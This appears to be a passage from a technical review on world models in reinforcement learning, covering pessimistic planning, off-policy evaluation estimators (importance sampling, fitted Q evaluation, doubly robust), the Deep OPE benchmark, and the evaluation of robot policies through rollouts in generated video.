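The uncertainty estimate often comes from an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately on the same records. The models should agree where records are plentiful, but each fills the gaps differently where records are sparse, so the spread of their predictions serves as u.

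In the earlier example, an unfamiliar plan worth 5 might score 12.5 and beat a familiar plan worth 10. If its uncertainty is 3 and λ is 1, its score drops to 9.5 and the planner keeps the familiar plan. The same penalty would also reject an unfamiliar plan that is truly worth 12. Pessimism therefore guards against overestimates but rejects some real improvements, and a larger λ does more of both. Choosing λ well usually requires testing plans in the real environment, which people working from stored data are trying to avoid. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training and for every prediction.

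On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five predictors, and success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 61%. Correcting the position labels and fine-tuning a single model raised it to 82%.

### When the model is confidently wrong

A penalty only works if u is large where the model is wrong, but models trained on the same records can learn the same mistake. In the hospital whose records leave out severity, every model in an ensemble would predict that the helpful drug is harmful, so u would be near zero and the penalty would subtract almost nothing. The penalty even steers the planner towards such errors, because it removes the plans on which the models disagree and leaves those on which they all make the same mistake.

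In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a different way this can happen in the type of world model used by Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images. They trained models on four simulated control tasks, added an ensemble of five predictors, and ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states. From unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing.

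Berger and colleagues' explanation is that the rollouts drift towards situations that were common in training. For example, a model might start with a robot in an odd, half-fallen pose and predict a normal running stride a few steps later. All five predictors can predict what follows a normal stride, so they agree, although the real robot is on the floor. Situations common in training also tended to have high rewards, and the rollouts systematically overestimated reward. The evidence for the drift comes from plots of the models' internal codes, which the researchers treat as observations, not proof. By contrast, in a model that predicted a robot's physical state directly, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable and the disagreement stayed high.

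Tian and colleagues found a related limit when they tried to detect failing plans from the model's own output. On problems that the search had already solved, they measured how well various scores separated later plans that still worked from those that no longer did, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. Measures of how unusual the prediction looked reached at most 0.63. The search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked like a normal arrival at the goal, so failing and working plans looked much the same.

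### Comparing a plan with a reference

Instead of asking whether a plan's score is high, a system can ask whether the plan clearly beats what the agent would have done anyway. MuZero's policy prior has a similar effect, since it keeps the search close to familiar actions. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, make the comparison explicit:

1. Search for the best plan in the model.
2. Take the sequence of actions that the agent's own policy would choose from the same state.
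3. Run both sequences through the model four more times with fresh random draws.
4. Accept the plan only if its average return exceeds the policy's by more than twice the standard deviation of the policy's four returns. Otherwise, follow the policy.

The fresh runs in step 3 matter because of the selection effect. Part of the winning plan's score may come from lucky draws during the search. New draws remove that part but, as Tran and Yu acknowledge, they don't remove an error that the model makes in every run.

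The acceptance rule was tested by restoring 1,800 simulator states and letting the agent continue for 50 steps from each. In 1,054 of those states, the policy alone failed. Planning succeeded in 44 of them with the rule and in 25 without it. In the other 746, the policy alone succeeded. Planning turned 13 of those successes into failures with the rule and 31 without it.

The rule also improved learning when Tran and Yu used planning only to collect training data. On three tasks that need precise manipulation, the final policy succeeded 53% of the time with the rule, compared with 32% when the agent accepted every plan. On one of the three tasks, accepting every plan worked slightly better.

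The comparison is a poor test of any single plan. Even among the tenth of plans with the clearest predicted advantage, only about 42% improved on the policy. It also takes a lot of compute, because the system runs the full search, about 4,000 short rollouts per decision, before it can reject the result.

Tian and colleagues use a less demanding reference. They train a small network on real recordings to work out, from two successive states, the total action that led from one to the other. During planning, they apply it to the predicted states and penalise plans whose actions don't match its estimates. On Wall, this raised success from 39% to 76%, and it added at most 3.1% to planning time across the tasks they timed. But it brought no significant gain on the six combinations where long searches had done little damage, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%.

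### Retraining on the planner's failures

None of these defences corrects the model. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), Sommer and Schilling describe an error that a planner could hardly avoid without new data. They trained a network to improve plans step by step, using a fixed world model to judge each version. Training therefore favoured any change that improved the predicted result, whether or not the improvement was real. In one simulated task, an arm has to pick up a cube and move it to a goal. Looking at the failures, they found that one of their world models, LeWM, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. A better search doesn't help here, because a missed grasp works as well in the model as a successful one.

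So they let the trained planner act in the simulator and recorded what happened. They trained the world model a little further on an equal mix of these episodes and the original expert data, then retrained the planner. This is a version of Sutton's Dyna loop. The table shows success rates for two world models. About 56% of these goals count as reached if the arm does nothing, so the last two columns give the planner's gain over that baseline as a share of the largest possible gain.

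| World model | Success before | Success after | Share of room before | Share of room after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

After retraining, missed grasps that LeWM predicted as successes became much rarer, though Sommer and Schilling say that retraining reduces the planner's exploitation of model errors without eliminating it. A second round didn't help LeWM, while the PLDM result needed two. Each round used 3,600 episodes with a flawed planner in control. Running them is easy in a simulator, slow and hard on the equipment with a real arm, and unacceptable with patients.

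In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) try to find the model's weak points more deliberately. They trained a video world model on 200 simulated tasks and sorted its failures into three kinds. It can misread the starting scene, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one. It can ignore the action, or it can drift into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong. They argue that all three come from gaps in coverage.

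Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals that need no extra training. The first turns a predicted code into a picture and back, and measures how much the code changes. The second measures how much the prediction moves during the last stages of its computation. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with rollout quality had a magnitude of about 0.8. However, those sequences came from recordings, and Hansen and Wang did not check the signals on plans that a search had optimised against the model. On such plans, the scores that Tian and colleagues tried did little better than chance.

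The signals seem more useful for deciding what data to collect. Hansen and Wang had a planner look for actions that would produce a high warning signal, carried them out, and trained the model on the results. With 50 such episodes for each of ten new tasks, the average score of a planner using the model rose from 0.276 to 0.325, on a scale from 0 to 1. Expert episodes raised it to 0.362. Training on 50 episodes of random actions per task made the model's video predictions far more accurate but lowered the planner's score to 0.228. Each score is based on three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be noise.

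Some of these errors come from incorrect data rather than gaps in coverage. On the Wall task, the records covered the relevant movements, but their position labels were wrong. When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on the original labels, it solved 42% of 50 test problems, compared with 84% when they used corrected labels.

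## How can a policy be scored from another policy's records?

Off-policy evaluation scores a target policy from a behaviour policy's records. The four main methods are importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation, rollouts in a learned model, and a doubly robust combination. All four assume coverage and no confounding, but they fail in different ways.

### Reweighting the records

*Importance sampling* needs no model of the environment. It gives a recorded episode more weight if the target policy was likelier than the behaviour policy to act that way. Let b be the behaviour policy and π the target policy. The ratio for step t is

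ρ_t = π(a_t | s_t) / b(a_t | s_t)

An episode's weight is the product of these ratios over its H steps, and the estimate is

V_IS = average over episodes of (ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_H) × return

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this estimate is unbiased however large the environment is, meaning that its average over many datasets of the same kind equals the true value. It requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Evaluators who don't have these probabilities must estimate them, usually by training a model to imitate that policy.

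The trouble is the product. Suppose the behaviour policy picks between two actions at random for 10 steps, and the target policy always takes the first. On average, one record in 1,024 matches the target policy throughout. That record gets a weight of 1,024 and all the others get zero. If the target policy's true return is 1, a dataset of 1,000 records gives these estimates:

| Matching records | Probability | Estimate |
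|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0 |
| One | 37% | 1.02 |
| Two | 18% | 2.05 |
| Three or more | 8% | 3.07 or higher |

The average over all possible datasets is exactly 1, but a hospital has only one dataset, and its result may be far from 1. With 20 steps, about one record in a million matches. Similar policies are much easier to compare. If the behaviour policy took the first action 90% of the time, about a third of the 10-step records would match.

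Two refinements help somewhat. The step-wise version weights each reward only by the actions leading up to it, so a reward at step 3 needs three matching actions instead of ten. This doesn't help in the boat example, where the only reward comes when the boat docks. *Weighted* importance sampling divides the estimate by the average weight, so the result is a weighted average of the recorded returns. It has a small bias but varies less. In the boat example, the estimate is exactly 1 if at least one record matches and undefined if none does.

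Jiang and Li prove that if evaluators don't assume the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, every unbiased estimator has a minimum variance that grows with the squared weights. If the 10-step task ends in a win (1) or a loss (0) with equal probability, the standard error from 1,000 records is at least 0.51. The true value lies between 0 and 1, so an estimate with that much error is nearly useless.

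### Joining up pieces of different records

*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) makes the assumption that importance sampling avoids. It trains a network Q(s, a) to estimate the return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. Training repeats the update

Q(s, a) ← average of r + γ Q(s', a'), with a' chosen by the target policy

This is a Bellman update computed from recorded transitions. In the 10-step example, about 500 of the 1,000 records contain the first action at any given step. FQE can join step 1 of one record to step 2 of another, so no single record has to match the policy being scored at every step.

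Estimating Q with a network fails if the state leaves out something from the past that matters, or if the network can't represent the true values. It can also fail because the target policy chooses a', and the behaviour policy may rarely have taken that action in s'. The network then has to extrapolate to estimate Q(s', a'), and the update passes any error in that estimate back to earlier states.

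Weights can also apply to single steps instead of whole episodes. Each step's weight is then the *occupancy ratio*, which is how often its state and action occur under the target policy divided by how often they occur in the records. If the state in the example is just the step number and there is no discounting, each recorded first action gets a weight of 2 instead of 1,024. But nobody knows this ratio in advance, so it has to be estimated. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) describes it as the solution of an equation much like the one for Q, so estimating it brings difficulties similar to those of estimating Q.

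The most direct way to evaluate a policy with a world model is to run rollouts in the model. The evaluator samples a starting state, lets the target policy act inside the model until the episode ends, adds up the discounted rewards, and averages the totals over several rollouts. Chen and colleagues used ten rollouts of 1,000 steps to score each policy with GALILEO, their adversarially trained model. More rollouts reduce the noise, but their average approaches the policy's value in the model, which may differ from its value in the world. Prediction errors also affect later steps, because the policy reacts to predicted states. Yu and colleagues observe that many world models predict well from real histories but much less accurately in such rollouts.

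Jiang and Li group fitted models with fitted value functions. Both give steadier estimates than importance sampling, but with a bias that is hard to measure from the data.

### A wrong prediction that still helps

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses importance sampling only to correct the prediction's error. For a single decision, it is

V_DR = V̂(s) + ρ (r − Q̂(s, a))

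Q̂ is the predicted return of each action, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the target policy's choices.

Suppose the behaviour policy again picks between two actions at random, the target policy always takes the first, and the first action always earns 10. Then ρ is 2 for records with the first action and 0 for records with the second. The table shows what each kind of record contributes under different predictions for the first action.

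| Predicted reward | Record with first action | Record with second action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 13 | 7 | 10 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| −20 | 40 | −20 | 10 |

The average is right in every row, because the prediction cancels out. The estimator adds V̂ once and subtracts ρQ̂, whose average under the behaviour policy is

Σ b(a | s) × [π(a | s) / b(a | s)] × Q̂(s, a) = Σ π(a | s) Q̂(s, a) = V̂(s), summed over actions a

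Only the average of ρr remains, and that is the true value. The prediction affects the spread of the estimates but not their average. Compared with predicting 0, which gives ordinary importance sampling, a prediction of 7 cuts the spread to less than a third even though it is wrong by 3, and a prediction of −20 triples it. So a wrong model can make the estimate much more precise without biasing it, provided the behaviour probabilities are right and the model is less wrong than a guess of zero.

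The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Suppose evaluators think the first action had a probability of 0.4 when it was really 0.5. Its weight becomes 2.5, and importance sampling gives 12.5 instead of the true value, 10. The doubly robust estimate is 10.75 with a prediction of 7, and exactly 10 with the correct prediction. Its bias is the product of the two errors, so it is zero when either error is zero. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) extends this property to endless tasks by using ratios for states instead of whole episodes. If a hidden confounder makes both the weights and the predictions wrong, this protection is lost.

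For longer episodes, Jiang and Li apply the correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

V_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t (r_t + γ V_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

The guarantee holds only if the records used for the correction were not also used to fit Q̂ or choose the target policy. Evaluators can split the records in half, fit on one half and correct on the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. The horizon problem also returns when outcomes are random. A good Q̂ removes the variance from the behaviour policy's choices, but the growing weights still multiply the variance from chance in the environment.

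In a Mountain Car experiment, a simulated car had to climb a hill, and the records came from random driving over 100 steps. With a suitable split of the data, the doubly robust estimator had lower error than both forms of importance sampling for all four target policies. On a sailing task, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four target policies.

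### The Deep OPE benchmark

By 2019 there were many estimators but little agreement on how to compare them. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) argued that inconsistent experiments made it hard for practitioners to choose one, and introduced an early benchmark. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) added harder simulated tasks, including mazes, a robot hand and robots with many joints.

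Each task in Fu and colleagues' benchmark, Deep OPE, comes with a fixed set of records and 10 to 96 policies to score. They found each policy's true value by running it for at least 1,000 episodes. Half of the benchmark is deliberately favourable, with records that cover the environment well and policies learned from those same records. In the other half, the records come from sources such as random exploration and human demonstrations, and the policies were trained separately online. The benchmark compares the estimates with the true values by absolute error, rank correlation, and selection regret, here applied to policies instead of plans.

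The early results were poor. On 15 tasks with three simulated robots from the harder half, the mean rank correlation was 0.14 for FQE, 0.14 for importance sampling and 0.09 for the doubly robust estimator, where 0 is no better than chance. The results also varied widely. FQE scored 0.78 on expert records of HalfCheetah, the running robot, but −0.33 on expert records of a one-legged hopper, where it tended to rank better policies lower.

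The doubly robust method's low score is consistent with the theory. Fu and colleagues withheld the behaviour probabilities because companies whose systems mix machine learning with hand-written rules often can't log them. Estimators had to infer the probabilities, which removes the method's guarantee. Episodes on these tasks can also last 1,000 steps.

### Models built for a change of policy

Later work improved the rankings mainly by improving rollouts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable*, start from the fact that a learned model can't be accurate everywhere. One that has to predict a robot's walking, running and jumping will compromise between them. Their *policy-conditioned model* (PCM) adjusts its predictions to the policy under evaluation:

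1. A recurrent network reads the states and actions so far and compresses them into a code.
2. The dynamics model receives this code along with the current state and action, and predicts the next state.
3. During training, a third network has to predict the policy's action from the code, which forces the code to describe the policy.

The code helps an imperfect model focus its limited accuracy on the situations the current policy creates. A perfect model would not need it, because the environment's response to an action doesn't depend on who chose the action. The benefit to an imperfect model grows as the target policy moves away from the recorded ones, then shrinks once it is too far from all of them. The benefit also depends on having records from varied policies.

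On three Deep OPE tasks, PCM's mean normalised error was 0.21, compared with 0.51 for a model without policy conditioning. Adding a similar recurrent network without the training step for the code reduced the error to 0.37, so not all of the gain came from the conditioning. *WHALE* (2024) applies the same idea to larger world models.

*ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) aims instead to reduce the build-up of errors. An ordinary model uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, about a thousand times in a 1,000-step episode. ADM-v2 encodes one state, then passes only the actions through a recurrent network for a few steps before encoding a predicted state again. This window was two to six steps long, depending on the task. The policy still chooses its actions from predicted states, so errors can affect later predictions, but they accumulate more slowly.

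Lin and colleagues compared estimators on the same 15 Deep OPE tasks, taking the figures for the first three from the 2021 benchmark:

| Estimator | Normalised error | Rank correlation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQE | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Importance sampling | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Doubly robust | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Ensemble of one-step models | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| ADM, first version | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
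| ADM-v2 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

On this evidence, full-length rollouts in a good model rank policies best, at least for simulated robots. The comparison comes from the ADM-v2 paper and leaves out PCM. On the three tasks for which both methods' papers give normalised errors, PCM's error averaged 0.21 and ADM-v2's averaged 0.29, though the setups may have differed. Rollouts are also better suited to robot simulators, which are nearly deterministic, than to hospitals. Even in simulation, ADM-v2 did poorly on expert records of a two-legged walker, where its rank correlation was 0.15 and its regret was 0.44, compared with a regret of 0.06 for FQE.

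Lin and colleagues also trained policies on full-length rollouts, with a penalty for uncertainty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) trains policies without this penalty and finds that compounding errors then matter more, so it cuts rollouts short when necessary.

### A correct ranking with wrong values

A method can rank policies well while estimating their values poorly. On medium-quality records of the hopper, ADM-v2 had a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with −0.29 for FQE, and a regret of only 0.08. But its normalised error was 0.58, slightly worse than FQE's 0.55.

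As with the boat model, an error shared by every candidate doesn't change their order, but it can distort a comparison with the policy already in use. Suppose the best new policy is actually worth 15, but an estimator scores it 35. If the current policy earns 20, which its own records show directly, owners who trusted the estimate would replace it with a worse policy. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that deployment may require an absolute estimate, because a ranking can't show how costly or dangerous the best candidate would be.

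### Choosing an estimator without the answers

Deep OPE could measure which estimators did well because simulators supplied the true values. Someone with only records doesn't have those values, and testing on held-out data, the usual substitute in machine learning, doesn't work. A held-out record contains one reward and one next state, so it doesn't show what the target policy would have earned.

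Checking whether successive estimates are consistent with each other seems a natural alternative, but it can favour the wrong answer. Suppose a boat at a fork drifts with equal probability into a good channel worth 10 or a bad one worth 0. The correct estimates are 5 for the fork, 10 and 0. A rival set of estimates is 5, 7.5 and 2.5. Score each set by its squared one-step errors, comparing every estimate with the reward plus the next estimate:

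| Estimates | Error at the fork | Error in the channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (5, 10, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Rival (5, 7.5, 2.5) | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

The rival scores better because its two channels look more alike, so the boat's random drift seems less surprising. Van der Laan and colleagues note that removing this effect directly requires either two independent outcomes from the same state and action, which records rarely contain, or an extra regression that needs tuning.

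Their own method compares the candidates with each other. For candidates Q_i and Q_j, it computes on held-out records

average of (Q_i(s, a) − Q_j(s, a)) × (Q_i(s, a) − r − γ Q_i(s', a'))

It takes the size of this average, subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two candidates, and selects the candidate whose worst score against any rival is lowest. If Q_j is correct, the first factor is Q_i's error. In the boat example, before the penalty, the correct estimates score 0 against the rival, which scores 3.1 against them. On Deep OPE, the basic version did about as well as an earlier tournament method and was often more accurate on the hopper. Its theoretical guarantees are relative to the best candidate, so it can still return a bad estimate if every candidate is bad.

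The same circularity affects attempts to certify a world model. Suppose engineers show that their model's scores for ten policies agree with FQE's. FQE's scores are also unverified predictions about actions nobody took, so the agreement is not direct evidence of the policies' real returns.

### What evaluators can check

*Effective sample size* shows how many records an importance-sampling estimate really rests on. For weights w, it is

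(Σw)² / Σw²

In the hospital example with 100 treated patients, the 80 severe cases each had a weight of 1.25 and the 20 mild cases each had a weight of 5, so the effective sample size is 200² / 625 = 64. In the 10-step example with one matching record, it is 1. A low effective sample size is a clear warning that the estimate may be unreliable, but confounding is possible even when it is high.

Comparing estimators is informative when they tend to fail in different ways. Importance sampling usually fails through noise and a learned model through bias, so a large disagreement between them suggests that at least one has failed. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because they use the same records and can share a mistake, as the models in an ensemble can. A learned model must also reproduce the behaviour policy's own return, which evaluators can check against held-out records,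 but passing this test doesn't establish that the model can score other policies.

Confidence intervals need care when weights are large. A standard guarantee for unbiased estimators, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin of

range × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of records and δ the accepted chance of error. For returns between 0 and 1 in the 10-step example, the weighted returns range from 0 to 1,024. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is ±44. Practitioners therefore often use the observed spread instead, but in the 38% of datasets without a match, every weighted return is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. For model rollouts, an interval based on their spread measures the noise between rollouts and leaves out the model's bias.

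Even imperfect intervals can make policy selection safer. Jiang and Li chose the candidate with the highest lower bound, and kept the behaviour policy if no candidate's bound exceeded the behaviour policy's value. With good candidates, doubly robust estimates led to larger improvements than importance sampling, which rejected policies that differed much from the behaviour policy. With deliberately bad candidates, doubly robust estimates were at least as safe as importance sampling when both used 5,000 records and the same margin.

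A small real trial is the only check here that measures the target policy's return directly. A hundred real episodes of the win-or-lose task would give a standard error of at most 0.05, however many steps each one has, compared with at least 0.51 from the 1,000 old records. Evaluators can use the estimates to shortlist policies and try only those. Deep OPE measures the quality of such a shortlist by regret@k, which compares the best policy in the estimated top k with the best overall. The trial also provides a few true returns for testing the estimator, but only for policies that the estimator rated highly.

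## Do policy tests inside generated video match tests on real robots?

Robot developers have begun to score policies with rollouts in a world model that generates video. Many robot policies now take camera images and a written instruction as input and return movements, so a model that generates realistic camera images can take the place of the robot and its surroundings. A test runs as follows:

1. Photograph the start of a task with the robot's own cameras, and write an instruction such as "put the banana in the basket".
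2. Give both to the policy, which returns a short series of movements, often about a second's worth.
3. Give the movements to the video model, which generates what the cameras would record.
4. Give the last generated frames back to the policy, and repeat until time runs out.
5. Have a judge decide from the video whether the robot completed the task. The judge can be a person, a vision-language model or a classifier trained to recognise success.

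The share of successful rollouts is the policy's predicted success rate. Only the first photographs are real, so an error in one generated frame can change every later movement. Researchers check the method by running the same policies on a real robot or in a conventional simulator and comparing the two sets of success rates.

### Scores for agreement

Three scores are common. *Pearson correlation*, written r, measures how close the real and predicted rates come to lying on a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation. *Pairwise ranking accuracy* is the share of policy pairs that both tests put in the same order. *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) also counts how much each mistake matters:

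MMRV = average over policies i of the largest |R_i − R_j| among policies j that the model ranks wrongly against i

R is the real success rate, and a policy with no wrongly ranked partner contributes zero. Here are four invented policies and two invented models:

| | Real | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| Policy B | 20% | 75% | 20% |
| Policy C | 30% | 80% | 45% |
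| Policy D | 40% | 85% | 35% |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 100% | 83% |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average error | | 52.5 points | 5 points |

Model X is perfect on all three scores, yet a factory that relied on it and needed a policy to succeed at least 60% of the time would accept all four policies when it should accept none. With Model Y, the factory would correctly reject all four, but Model Y ranks C first, which gives a selection regret of 10 percentage points. Model X is therefore more useful if the factory wants to pick the best policy, and Model Y if it wants to know whether any policy is good enough.

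### WorldGym

Quevedo, Liang and Yang introduced the system now called WorldGym in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025). They trained one video model on recordings from nine robots and from LIBERO, a conventional simulator of tabletop tasks. They then tested a robot policy called OpenVLA, and three versions of it with random noise added to their movements, in both LIBERO and the video model. The video model's training data included some of OpenVLA's runs.

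| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in generated video |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, Long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| More noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| Most noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues stress that the video model preserved the order of the four task groups and of the three noisy policies. But it underestimated the familiar policy and overestimated the unfamiliar ones, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. Averaged over the four task groups, OpenVLA succeeded about 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in video, while the slightly noisy version succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in video. The standard error on that 50% is 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the video results still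 fail to show a true gap of more than 50 points.

The final version, *WorldGym* (2026), tests policies built for real robots, starting from real camera frames, and reports a correlation of 0.78 with real success rates.

### The Veo study

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team compared generated and real tests on a larger scale in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team adapted Veo 2, a general video generator, to produce matching views from a two-armed robot's four cameras. It tested eight versions of one policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged the results. Across the whole study, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials.

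The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted rates rose in step with the real ones, though they were lower throughout.

The team also tested scenes that differed from the training data. An image editor altered the overhead photograph, for example by adding a soft toy or a coloured cloth, and a second version of Veo filled in the other three views. The researchers then built the same scenes on a real table. For the strongest policy, the video model correctly predicted that extra objects would hurt performance least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, though both rest on only a few conditions. The videos also suggested that many failures happened because the robot went for the wrong object, such as a banana when it was told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush.

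The team also used the same editing to search for unsafe behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, selected scenes that contained a hazard and a somewhat ambiguous request. The team left out plainly dangerous requests because a filter could reject those without running the policy. In one generated video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

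This is a good use for generated video, since nobody should test how a robot behaves around people's hands by trial and error. A confirmed hazard is useful even if the model's success rates are wrong. A search that finds no hazards is much weaker evidence, because the team does not report how many the method misses.

### Training on failures

Most robot recordings are demonstrations by skilled operators. In them, a cup nearly always rises after a gripper closes around it, so a model can learn to show the cup rising even after a poor grip. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *dWorldEval* that the WorldGym model generated a successful pickup when given the movements of a missed grasp.

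One remedy is to add failed runs to the training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues added 1,000 to the 5,500 expert demonstrations from LIBERO, but they argue that this isn't enough because nobody can record every way to fail. They also blame the way most video models receive actions. These models are usually built from a general video generator, with the robot's movements added as a secondary input, and what the generator learned from ordinary video can override that input. dWorldEval instead puts images, words and movements into one sequence and learns to fill in the missing parts.

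To test how well generated video responds to actions, the researchers compared its frame-to-frame changes with those in real video. WorldGym's error rose from 0.35 on expert runs to 0.65 on failed ones, while dWorldEval's rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. They also replaced some of the movements given to dWorldEval with movements from other episodes. The more they replaced, the less its predicted success rates agreed with the true ones. With the correct movements, the correlation between predicted and true success rates was 0.91 in LIBERO, 0.93 in RoboTwin (a simulator of two-armed robots) and 0.92 on a real two-armed robot.

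Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PiL-World*, also trained on failures. They fine-tuned a robot policy on successful demonstrations only, and their video model on both successes and failed attempts by human operators. They then compared the model with Ctrl-World, an earlier video model, on three real tasks, with three people judging each result:

| Task | Real success | Ctrl-World | PiL-World |
|---|---|---|---|
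| Sort cubes | 83.3% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| Stack bowls | 96.7% | 24.1% | 92.5% |
| Stack blocks | 50.0% | 4.9% | 33.3% |

The average gap from the real success rate fell from 63.2 percentage points with Ctrl-World to 12.0 with PiL-World. It's hard to attribute this improvement to the failed attempts in PiL-World's training data, because a model trained mostly on successes should be too optimistic, and Ctrl-World was far too pessimistic. PiL-World also differs from Ctrl-World in several other ways, and Ma, Su and colleagues measured the effect of removing only one part, the model's memory of recent frames. Ctrl-World still ranked the three tasks correctly, so a test of ranking alone would have missed its errors.

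### Contact, drift and the judge

Robots in generated video usually move correctly through empty space, but errors appear when they touch something. Quevedo and colleagues saw an orange disappear during a grasp, and the Veo team saw an object appear from nowhere. Stacking is especially difficult because a block a few millimetres out of place can bring down the tower. In PiL-World's block-stacking videos, the first obvious impossibility came on average 43% of the way through.

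Errors also build up over time. Li, Zhou and colleagues measured this *drift* by giving dWorldEval a series of movements and then their reverse, so that the last image should match the first. The difference between the first and last images was 0.13 with five steps each way and 0.24 with 20. Without the model's memory of earlier frames, it reached 0.41. Drift can make a good policy look bad, because the judge can no longer recognise the finished task. Eight-second episodes like those in the Veo study largely avoid the problem, but many useful tasks take longer.

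In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied these errors with a benchmark called WMBench. They took 324,000 short segments of generated video from entries to a public competition and joined them into episodes of 20 to 30 segments. People then scored each episode from 0 to 3, where a score of 2 or higher meant that the video reached the same outcome as the real robot.

Some standard measures of video quality favoured the wrong models. Background stability correlated at −0.45 with the human scores, because a model that ignores every action and shows a still picture has a perfectly stable background. The consistency of the main objects matched the human scores much better, with a correlation of 0.88.

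Ma, Wang and colleagues used these results to design their own model, also called GigaWorld-1. Its headline improvement of 14.9% is in the average of six video measures, relative to the strongest general-purpose video model. This figure doesn't directly measure how well GigaWorld-1 ranks policies. In a separate comparison on four tasks, GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of competition entries, which often overestimated success.

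The judge adds its own errors. When Quevedo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on real recordings with known outcomes, it missed 19% of the successes in one dataset. If a judge misses 19% of successes and never accepts a failure, a policy that succeeds in 80% of its videos scores about 65%, and one that succeeds in 40% scores about 32%. The first policy still ranks higher because both rates shrink by the same proportion. The ranking may change if the judge accepts more of one policy's failures, for instance because they look more like successes.

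The automatic judge in WMBench gave the same score as people on 87.8% of videos and was within one point on 99.2%. But the judge and people can be within one point and still disagree about whether the outcome was right, because that is what separates a 1 from a 2.

### What a high correlation can hide

Several developers report even higher correlations. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* reports 0.95 and *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports 0.989, each for eight policies. With only eight policies, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.74 to 0.99 under the usual statistical assumptions.

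One very bad policy can also produce most of the correlation. Suppose four policies succeed on real robots 5%, 80%, 82% and 84% of the time, and a model predicts 10%, 84%, 82% and 80%. The correlation is 0.996, although the model reverses the order of the three good policies, which are the ones developers mostly want to choose between.

Other studies treat each pair of policy and task as a separate point. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 over 12 such pairs. A model can do well on this test by predicting higher success rates for easier tasks, even if it can't correctly rank the policies on any of them.

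*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing five policies within each of 20 RoboTwin tasks and averaging the correlations. The best of seven video models reached 0.60, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Rerunning the same policies in the simulator gave 0.94, so chance variation in the success rates explains little of why the video models' correlations were low.

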